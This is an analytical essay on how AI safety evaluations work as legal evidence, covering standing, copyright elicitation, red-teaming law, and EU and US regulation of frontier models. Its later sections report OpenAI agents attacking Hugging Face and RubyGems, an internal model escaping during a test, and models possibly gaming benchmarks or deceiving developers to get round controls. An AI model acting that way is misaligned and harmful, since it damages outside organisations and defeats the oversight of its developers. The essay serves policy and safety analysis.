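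The formula for repeated attempts applies to safeguards too. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the safeguard, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This probably overstates the risk, since a request that gets through may not produce useful help, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But the single-attempt figure makes the safeguard look stronger than it would be against a persistent user.

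Proxies can overstate or understate a model's ability. A score overstates it if the model saw the answers during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in a collection METR drew on have public solutions. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model can complete about half the time. A METR researcher wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate how precise these estimates are, although he stood by the core results (METR 2026).

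The best way to deal with contamination is to write new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. Evaluators can also test models on real systems with the owner's permission. When AISI did this on its own live systems, several models found and exploited critical flaws that were previously unknown. But an experienced engineer found that many of the problems the models reported from reading source code were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit, so simply counting those reports would have overestimated the models.

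Developers often run the most important tests themselves, and they have a commercial interest in finding their models safe enough to sell. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much an outsider can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it rather than because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A safety argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, and it depends on accurate capability tests.

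Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

METR has since gained much better access. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over METR's risk analysis (Akinai, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Like Access*). Outside scrutiny had already proved useful in August. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search for security incidents had missed, and that set contained a fourth break-in.

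METR's second review, published in November, covered the risk that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

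Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on existing benchmarks may only show that the models learned in training to game them. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against accepted standards. Until AI evaluators have comparable standards, even an independent reviewer with full access will have to rely partly on judgement, and people outside the AI company will have to decide whose judgement to trust.

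## What an evaluation can and cannot prove in court

A judge and an evaluator can read the same report on Model M and correctly reach opposite decisions. If the evidence of danger is weak, the hospital loses its case, but a developer that follows the approach Anthropic and OpenAI have taken still adds safeguards.

| | Private suit in federal court | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the evidence | The plaintiff | The developer that wants to skip a protection |
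| The mistake to avoid | Restraining a company that would have harmed nobody | Leaving a dangerous model unprotected |
| What is enough | Certainly impending harm, or a substantial risk of it | A credible possibility that the model has the ability |
| Whose risk counts | The plaintiff's | Anyone's |

The thresholds differ because the two mistakes have different costs. Let *a* be the cost of an unnecessary safeguard, *b* the cost of leaving out a necessary one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Adding the safeguard has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × b. The safeguard is therefore worth adding when:

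p > a / (a + b)

If adding an unneeded safeguard is as harmful as leaving out a needed one, the safeguard is justified once the probability that it is needed exceeds 50%. This threshold matches the usual rule in civil cases that a party must prove its facts are more likely true than not. If leaving out a needed safeguard is 99 times as harmful as adding an unneeded one, the threshold is 1%.

Under the civil rule, the hospital must show that it more likely than not faces a *substantial risk* of an attack. It does not have to show that an attack itself is more likely than not. An expert with good crime statistics might prove that hospitals of this kind face a 20% chance of an attack each year. Another expert might believe there is a 20% chance that a gang has already decided to attack this hospital, and that the attack is certain if so. Both arrive at 20%, but the second expert's case depends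 on a gang that, by her own estimate, probably does not exist.

### What nine successes out of ten establish

The hospital's yearly risk from Model M is roughly the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(criminals get a usable copy) × P(they attack this hospital) × P(they succeed)

The test record is direct evidence only of the last one, the chance that an attack succeeds. The earlier example of 5,000 hospitals guessed that criminals have a 50% chance of getting the model and will attack ten hospitals if they do. If they choose at random, this hospital's risk is 0.5 × (10 / 5,000) × 0.9, or about 1 in 1,100. Even if Model M succeeded in all of a thousand further runs, the risk would rise only to about 1 in 1,000. But if police told the hospital that a gang already had a copy and was choosing between it and one other target, the risk would rise to 45%.

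The test record helps most in showing the nature of the injury. If Model M shut down simulated medical systems after breaking in, the hospital can describe a concrete harm. The hospital will have more trouble proving imminence, because no test can show when a criminal will act. Cost figures help a little with this. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the British test network had a median cost of $168 a run, which almost any criminal could afford, but that does not show that any particular person intends to attack.

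The hospital needs a comparison with other tools to show that its injury is traceable to this developer. Suppose criminals would succeed in 90 of 100 attacks with Model M and in 70 of 100 with a rival's model. Then only 20 of the 90 successes, or 22%, are due to Model M. The hospital could get that difference from an uplift study, but not from a test of Model M alone. A court order banning Model M could prevent only those 20 successes, since criminals would still succeed in 70 of 100 attacks with the rival's model.

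A criminal's free choice does not always defeat traceability. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), several states challenged a plan to ask about citizenship in the census, fearing that households with noncitizens would not respond and that this would cost the states federal money. The Supreme Court found standing even though not responding would have been illegal. The states had relied on predictable behaviour, with evidence that such households had responded at lower rates in the past. The hospital would need similar evidence, such as records of how quickly criminals had adopted earlier models for attacks on hospitals.

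### Fifteen expected victims, one chance in ten

An evaluator can add up small risks across a whole population, but the total can mislead a court if the harms would all come from one event. Imagine a 10% chance each year of a cyberattack that harms 100,000 of the 340 million people in the United States, chosen at random. Each person's yearly risk is:

0.1 × 100,000 / 340,000,000 = 1 in 34,000

An organisation with 500,000 members can expect about 15 of them to be harmed each year, several times the two to four expected cancers that satisfied the judges in the methyl bromide case. But that figure is an average. The attack happens in one year out of ten, and harms about 147 members when it does. The chance that at least one member is hurt in a given year therefore stays at about 10% once the organisation has several thousand members, however many more it recruits.

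Independent risks behave very differently. In the methyl bromide case, the lower estimate was 2.45 expected victims, which gave about a 91% chance (1 − e^(−2.45)) of at least one victim.

The organisation facing the cyberattack thus has six times as many expected victims but about a ninth of the chance that anyone is hurt. If 10,000 separate attacks each harmed one random person a year, the country's expected toll would be the same, but at least one member of the organisation would almost certainly be a victim.

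A court that looks only at the chance of at least one injury will therefore take frequent small harms more seriously than a single disaster with the same average toll. This is hard to defend as a way to set priorities, since a society can usually cope with scattered injuries more easily than 100,000 at once. But it follows from asking whether *this* plaintiff, or one of its members, will probably be hurt. A longer period helps the organisation because a 10% yearly risk becomes a 65% risk over ten years, but it also makes the injury look less imminent.

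### Who produced the output

Copyright plaintiffs already use capability elicitation, prompting a model until it reproduces their work and then offering the output as evidence. In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on what such models contain.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) recounts GEMA's argument that ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics and would reproduce large parts of them verbatim in response to simple queries. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on them. The judges were convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in two versions of the model. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that they treated the memorisation itself as a copy. On that reasoning, the latent capability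 to reproduce a song is already an infringement, even if no other user ever asks for it.

The court also relied on the simplicity of the prompts to decide who was responsible. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, it held OpenAI rather than its users liable for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and the model largely determined what came out. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists output filters among the ways OpenAI might comply. A filter would stop the chatbot from printing the lyrics, but if the memorised text is itself a copy, the copy would remain in the model. By June 2026 the case was pending before Munich's higher regional court.

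Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reports that the High Court found no "copies in the model", so the model was not an "infringing copy", which it would be unlawful to import or distribute. Getty had already dropped its claims about training and outputs, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Because the output claims were dropped, the court never decided whether the outputs infringed Getty's copyright.

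Getty has permission to appeal, and the appeal was still pending in May 2026. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The rulings conflict on the law less than the headlines suggested, because GEMA had near-verbatim text to show the judges and Getty's remaining copyright claim did not depend on a matching output. Neither ruling establishes what AI models in general contain.

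Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with Getty's watermarks. It lost that claim for two later versions because it had no evidence that anyone in Britain had generated a watermark with them in ordinary use.

The same issue is central to *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI. The newspaper filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI accused it of paying someone to exploit a bug with "deceptive prompts" that broke the terms of use, and wrote that the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes the *Times* calling the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper said it had only entered the opening words of its own articles. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims proceed.

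If the *Times* needed 20,000 attempts to get its 100 examples, the success rate was 0.5%. That rate would still produce 5,000 copies for every million similar requests, but few people ask a chatbot to continue an article they can already see. Records of real conversations can show how common such requests are, which the number of attempts cannot, and the court has ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed.

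A plaintiff needs to show much less at the start of a case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Stein relied on two ChatGPT outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels when he allowed authors to pursue a claim that such outputs infringed their books.

In a safety test, evaluators are right to work hard on their prompts, since a criminal would too. But in a lawsuit, that effort lets the developer argue that the evaluator caused the output. An evaluator who expects to testify about Model M should therefore report how the model responded to a simple request, how it responded after full elicitation, and how many attempts failed.

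### Getting test results in front of a judge or jury

The hospital does not have to prove its test results when it files its complaint, and judges relax the rules of evidence when they consider a preliminary injunction. At trial, however, the hospital would need an expert who satisfies Federal Rule of Evidence 702 to explain the results.

Under that rule, the party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

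A test on a cyber range does fairly well by these measures. Other evaluators can repeat it, recognise successes easily, and calculate a margin of error from the number of runs. The standards are less settled, since evaluators choose their own token budgets, tools and targets. Predictions that a model will turn against its developer would face more resistance, because the field has no accepted method for making them.

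An expert can also use a sound test to support a conclusion that goes too far. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed the PCBs he had encountered at work. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed cancer, but researchers had injected the mice with massive doses of PCBs, and the cancer was a different type from his. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony, reasoning that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

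Like the mouse study, many AI evaluations use an artificial proxy for the harm that people fear. An expert could safely testify that Model M can break into networks like the simulated one it was tested on. To testify that it could break into a particular hospital's network, she would have to compare that network with the simulated one and account for the hospital's security staff and monitoring. A judge would probably not let her testify that an attack is likely this year.

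State courts have their own rules on expert evidence. Florida adopted the *Daubert* approach in 2019, so it would apply to experts in the state's suit against OpenAI. In California, where the four nonprofits sued, a judge can exclude evidence from a new scientific technique if the relevant experts do not generally accept it. The nonprofits might find it easier to rely on the developers' own statements.

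### A developer's risk report as evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. The federal rules make an exception for an opposing party's own statements, including what its employees say about their work. The hospital could therefore use the risk report on Model M against the developer without calling the report's writers as witnesses. The developer generally could not offer the report's reassuring passages in its defence, although the judge could admit them if the hospital's extract was misleading without them.

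An outsider's review is harder to use as evidence. To rely on METR's criticism of an Anthropic report, the hospital would normally have to call someone from METR to testify, unless Anthropic had endorsed the criticism.

Such a report is evidence, but the developer can still argue that its earlier statement was wrong. How much the report proves also depends on its wording. When Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had a dangerous ability, it admitted uncertainty. OpenAI's later decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity is much closer to an admission that the model has the ability. Neither statement is an admission that anyone will use that ability against a particular victim. The statements would be most useful after an attack, as evidence that the developer could have foreseen it.

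A company that tests thoroughly and describes the danger frankly gives future plaintiffs better evidence than one that never tests, so companies have an incentive to write less. Their lawyers may advise vaguer language or supervise the tests to try to keep them confidential, but supervision does not always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons.

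Rule 407 protects some candour by barring plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. It does not cover warnings or safeguards that came before the accident, so it offers little protection to a developer that publishes its concerns about a capability nobody has used.

### Laws and contracts that hinder outside testing

A plaintiff who does not want to rely on the developer's tests needs independent ones. Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, the court can order the developer to provide evidence, but the plaintiff may need test results to get that far. Anyone who tests a public model without permission also has to consider computer-misuse law, copyright law and the developer's terms of service.

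The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database, which his department forbade, but the Court held that he had not violated the statute because he was entitled to use the database. A tester with a valid account who breaks a rule against jailbreaking is in a similar position. Her legal risk increases if the developer revokes her access. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to collect data from Facebook after being told to stop. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind companies or state prosecutors.

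Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Every three years the government can grant exemptions. In 2024 it considered one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section stressed the value of such research, and NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, supported an exemption. But the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing it in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian of Congress followed that recommendation.

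The Office concluded that the researchers probably were not violating section 1201. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials. A tester who spaces out her requests stays within the rate limit. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt. NTIA disagreed on one point, arguing that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention.

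In the Office's view, the researchers' obstacle was the companies' control over their own services. One group had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. An exemption from copyright law would not have restored those accounts. The researchers also said that fear of liability discouraged testing, but the Office found no specific project abandoned because of section 1201. They lost for much the same reasons as plaintiffs who lack standing: their fear was too general, section 1201 was not its source, and an exemption would not have helped.

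The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news" because it suggests that common testing methods are lawful under section 1201. That reading is fair, but the Office had a thin record and a court could disagree. The next round has begun, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence. The Office also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair. The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore continue, though in 2024 the Office declined to interpret it as covering research into bias and other undesirable outputs.

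*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed a more direct solution, in which developers would promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The paper notes that legal protection alone does not keep an account open. It also observes that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open models, because researchers can run them on their own computers without risking a ban. Outsiders may therefore know least about closed models, including the most capable ones.

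Legal protection for good-faith AI research remains largely voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that arranges security testing, published a standard promise for developers to treat such research as authorised and not take legal action over it. The promise binds only the developers that adopt it. Governments can go further by authorising particular tests, as Britain has set out to do for models that might generate images of child abuse.

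Even a tester with complete legal protection would usually have access to only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on. To repeat the test in which Model M succeeded nine times out of ten, she would need the developer's cooperation or an order from someone with the power to compel it.

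## Laws and regulators that act on capability itself

A legislature can give a regulator the access to Model M that an outside tester lacks, without anyone first having to show that an attack on a particular hospital is likely. But companies bound by such a law will often challenge it, and American judges have accepted some predictions of harm much more readily than others.

### Predictions that judges accept

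A federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including training, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organisation, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held by six to three that Congress could forbid this. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the training might free the group's resources for violence, make it look more legitimate, or help it use negotiations as cover while it prepared new attacks. He wrote that the government "is not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when it tries to prevent harm to national security.

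Justice Breyer dissented because he saw almost no evidence that teaching peaceful advocacy would lead to violence. The Court had accepted a chain of guesses from a government defending a criminal law, but three years later, in *Clapper*, it rejected a similar one from private plaintiffs trying to establish standing.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) involved something closer to a latent capability. Chinese law can compel TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to hand over information, and the app had about 170 million American users. Congress required ByteDance to sell the American business or have the app barred from US app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. It accepted that China might not yet have used ByteDance to get Americans' data, but found it sufficient that the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. President Trump then put off enforcing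 the law for about a year while he arranged a sale, so even a valid law may have little effect if the executive branch chooses not to enforce it.

Judges are less willing to trust a legislature's prediction of harm when a law restricts speech because of its content. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, citing studies that linked the games to aggression. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the state asked the Supreme Court to defer to its legislature's prediction. The Court refused and struck the law down because California could not show that the games directly caused harm.

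Lawmakers who want to restrict Model M should therefore be careful about what they regulate. A requirement to protect its weights from theft regulates a company's security and has little to do with speech. A ban on answering questions about network security would be much more like the video game law. The Supreme Court has not decided whether publishing a model's weights is itself a form of speech.

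Reporting duties usually raise a smaller free-speech problem, because governments can often make companies disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech, and xAI has challenged the state's training-data law on free-speech grounds.

### How much risk an agency must find

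An agency has less freedom than a legislature because it can use only the powers a statute gives it. The Clean Air Act, for example, once let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. When the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, manufacturers of lead additives objected that nobody had proved lead from cars was making people ill.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright held that a person can be in danger without ever suffering an injury. He also thought the probability an agency must show should depend on how severe the harm would be. Justice Ryan took a similar view five years later in the Wilsonville case. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead.

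The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was less successful with benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA had little data on low doses, but it assumed that no dose was safe and cut the legal workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case.

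Justice Stevens, in an opinion that only part of the majority joined, wrote that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour might well be. He did not require a precise calculation and allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions. In 1987 OSHA adopted the same limit again, this time with an estimate that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

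The two statutes are worded differently, and a future AI law could follow either. A regulator might act on Model M's test record and reasonable inferences about criminals under wording like that in *Ethyl*, but it would need more under the Benzene standard. The earlier estimate of one hospital's yearly risk, about 1 in 1,100, is close to Stevens's one in a thousand. But two of the three probabilities behind that estimate were guesses, and OSHA lost because it relied on assumptions where it needed evidence.

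A judge who accepts an agency's forecast can still hold that Congress never gave the agency the power to act. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims authority over a question of great economic and political importance. The FTC would face that objection if it used its general consumer protection powers to require AI developers to obtain licences. The Jeep recall was simpler because Congress had plainly told the regulator to deal with unsafe vehicles.

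### Europe's capability rule

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other and doesn't measure how dangerous they are. A model that led the field in 2024 would fall far short of today's leaders, even though it can still do everything it could do then.

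The Act therefore also has a fixed test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put it over the threshold, even if its abilities had hardly changed. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

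The computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of the model's danger, but a developer can estimate how much will be used before training begins. LawAI, a legal research group, told a California working group that thresholds based on computing power are an excellent first filter and that capability evaluations are a promising complement.

Once a model qualifies, its developer must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, developers should also report how the model performed when "fully elicited". These duties apply before anyone is hurt and require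 developers to look for abilities nobody has found yet.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the Commission can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to let it test a model.

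The Commission could use these powers to repeat the test of Model M without the developer's consent.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a safety report with each new model and give the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

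SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
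- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Model M fits this definition poorly. The first item does not include hacking tools, and if a criminal supervised the attack on the hospital, the model would have acted under human oversight. The harm must also come from one incident. A thousand separate hospital attacks costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage without reaching the threshold. Federal standing rules, by contrast, favour frequent small harms.

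SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state block a model.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* criticizes SB 53 because three of its four kinds of reportable incident also require actual harm. If a foreign government stole Model M's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or bodily injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a developer may find hard to judge. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition. LawAI wants the state to include stolen weights, escapes from a developer's controls and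 autonomous cyberattacks, whether or not they hurt anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators first passed would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, the part of the bill that would have acted most directly on a dangerous capability.

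Illinois has since added independent audits in SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes them as the main difference between that law and the other two. Under all three laws, the state mostly learns what developers choose to look for and report, a weakness that audits help with.

### Models that never reached the market

The EU AI Act generally applies to a model only after its developer has placed it on the market, which means making it commercially available in the EU for the first time. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples include offering a model through a chatbot, a mobile app or a cloud service. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, which can last a long time for a powerful model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023.

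Some internal use may count as placing a model on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission counts use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act could also apply when a developer abroad lets its staff in Europe use the output of an internal system. On that view, a company could not avoid the Act by keeping Model M for its own engineers.

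The Hugging Face break-in shows why these details matter. LawAI reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved and about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

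Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies rely on the research exemption, since the agents were taking part in a test. The exemption does not cover testing in "real-world conditions", but in the Act that phrase refers to planned trials of a system's intended purpose, which do not include an accidental escape.

The better argument for applying the Act comes from the duties it imposes. Developers must carry out adversarial tests and assess the risks that arise from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. It would be strange to require a dangerous test and ignore whether the developer ran it safely. This argument works well for Sol, which was on the market or headed there. It is much weaker for a model that no customer was going to use, so the Commission might have had no case if only the internal model had escaped.

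OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in even if the Act applied. The Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face, and LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to European regulators, but did not report its agents' earlier attack on RubyGems. The agents had flooded that service with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

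### The Commission's inquiries

In October 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied some documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI rules, considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

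According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could turn the inquiries into formal investigations that month or in January. Officials wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisation based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a reading that lawyers had disputed in October. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

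The AI Office can demand details of how a company contains its models without first having to survive a motion to dismiss or show that the company injured anyone. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* notes that such a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Two proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill grew out of a June draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

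The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's figures of 10²⁶ operations, 50 people and $1 billion. It also covers help with a "cyber weapon", so it would fit Model M better than SB 53 does. Developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no harm followed.

A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of each. This test resembles Justice Ryan's weighing of probability against loss and has the same difficulty with enormous but unlikely losses.

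The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, but the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Either order could cover a model's development or internal use as well as its release. Violators could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a judge would have to enforce the order without requiring proof of irreparable harm.

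"Imminent" is less demanding in the bill than in *Clapper*, because the bill requires only a present or impending *risk*, while *Clapper* required a certainly impending *injury*. If a criminal gang stole Model M and the gang's likely targets were large enough, the Secretary could find that the risk was already present without predicting when the gang would attack.

In October 2026 Politico published a different bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill uses the same damage thresholds but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies further differences.

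| | FRONTIER Act | Leaked Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce petitions |
| What the government needs | A written finding of a present or impending catastrophic risk | Proof in court of a foreseeable and imminent risk |
| How judges treat the government's view | They can reject a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | They decide every question without deference |
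| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce | Register and certify themselves |

The Anthropic draft would put the government in something like the hospital's position. Commerce would not need to show an injury of its own, but it would have to prove that a disaster was imminent, and evaluations are poor evidence of when one would happen. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That omission matters less than it seems, because the judge would already have to find a risk of mass injury or enormous damage.

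Calvin also argues that the bill could make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. According to Hashim, it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could block much of what Florida and the four nonprofits want. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but it would preserve general laws that do not single out AI developers. The state suits rely mainly on such laws, including public nuisance.

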